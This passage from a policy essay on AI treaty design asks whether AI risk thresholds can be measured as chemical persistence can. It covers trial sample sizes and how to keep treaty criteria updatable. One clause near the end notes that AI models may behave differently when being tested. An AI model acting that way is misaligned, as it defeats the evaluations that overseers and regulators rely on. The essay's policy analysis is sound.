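Critics can fairly object that all of this assumes a standard of measurement nobody has. A laboratory can measure how long a chemical lasts in water, and another can repeat the test. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the views of critics of nuclear comparisons, who point out that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks.

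The developers' own policies support the objection. Anthropic used to commit to specified tests. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, but warns that parties may have very different ideas of a good assessment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also moves toward such arguments, and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It is hard to see how 150 governments would agree on a number if the companies can't.

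The chemical treaties rely on numbers less than the objection suggests. A half-life measures persistence, which is only one part of what makes a chemical dangerous. The Stockholm committee passed chlorpyrifos although the chemical missed some of the numerical thresholds, and the committee had no such threshold for judging whether harm was likely and serious. Some parts of an AI standard can already be numerical too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A committee could set a threshold for a trial like Active Site's, such as a doubling in the share of novices who succeed when they have access to the model.

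Measuring that would take a large, expensive study. If 6.6% of people succeed without the model, as in the trial, a study needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, which is more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. Developers would have released stronger models by the time the results came in.

The comparison with chemicals fails here. Chlorpyrifos has the same half-life it had in 1965, but AI models keep changing and may behave differently when they are being tested. An AI standard would need regular replacement, so the Stockholm arrangement, in which the criteria are harder to change than the list, would suit it badly. Drafters could instead split the criteria into a description of the danger and the tests for it. The description, with its baseline year and level of harm, would change only by consensus, while the committee could replace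 the tests by a two-thirds vote whenever new models made them obsolete.
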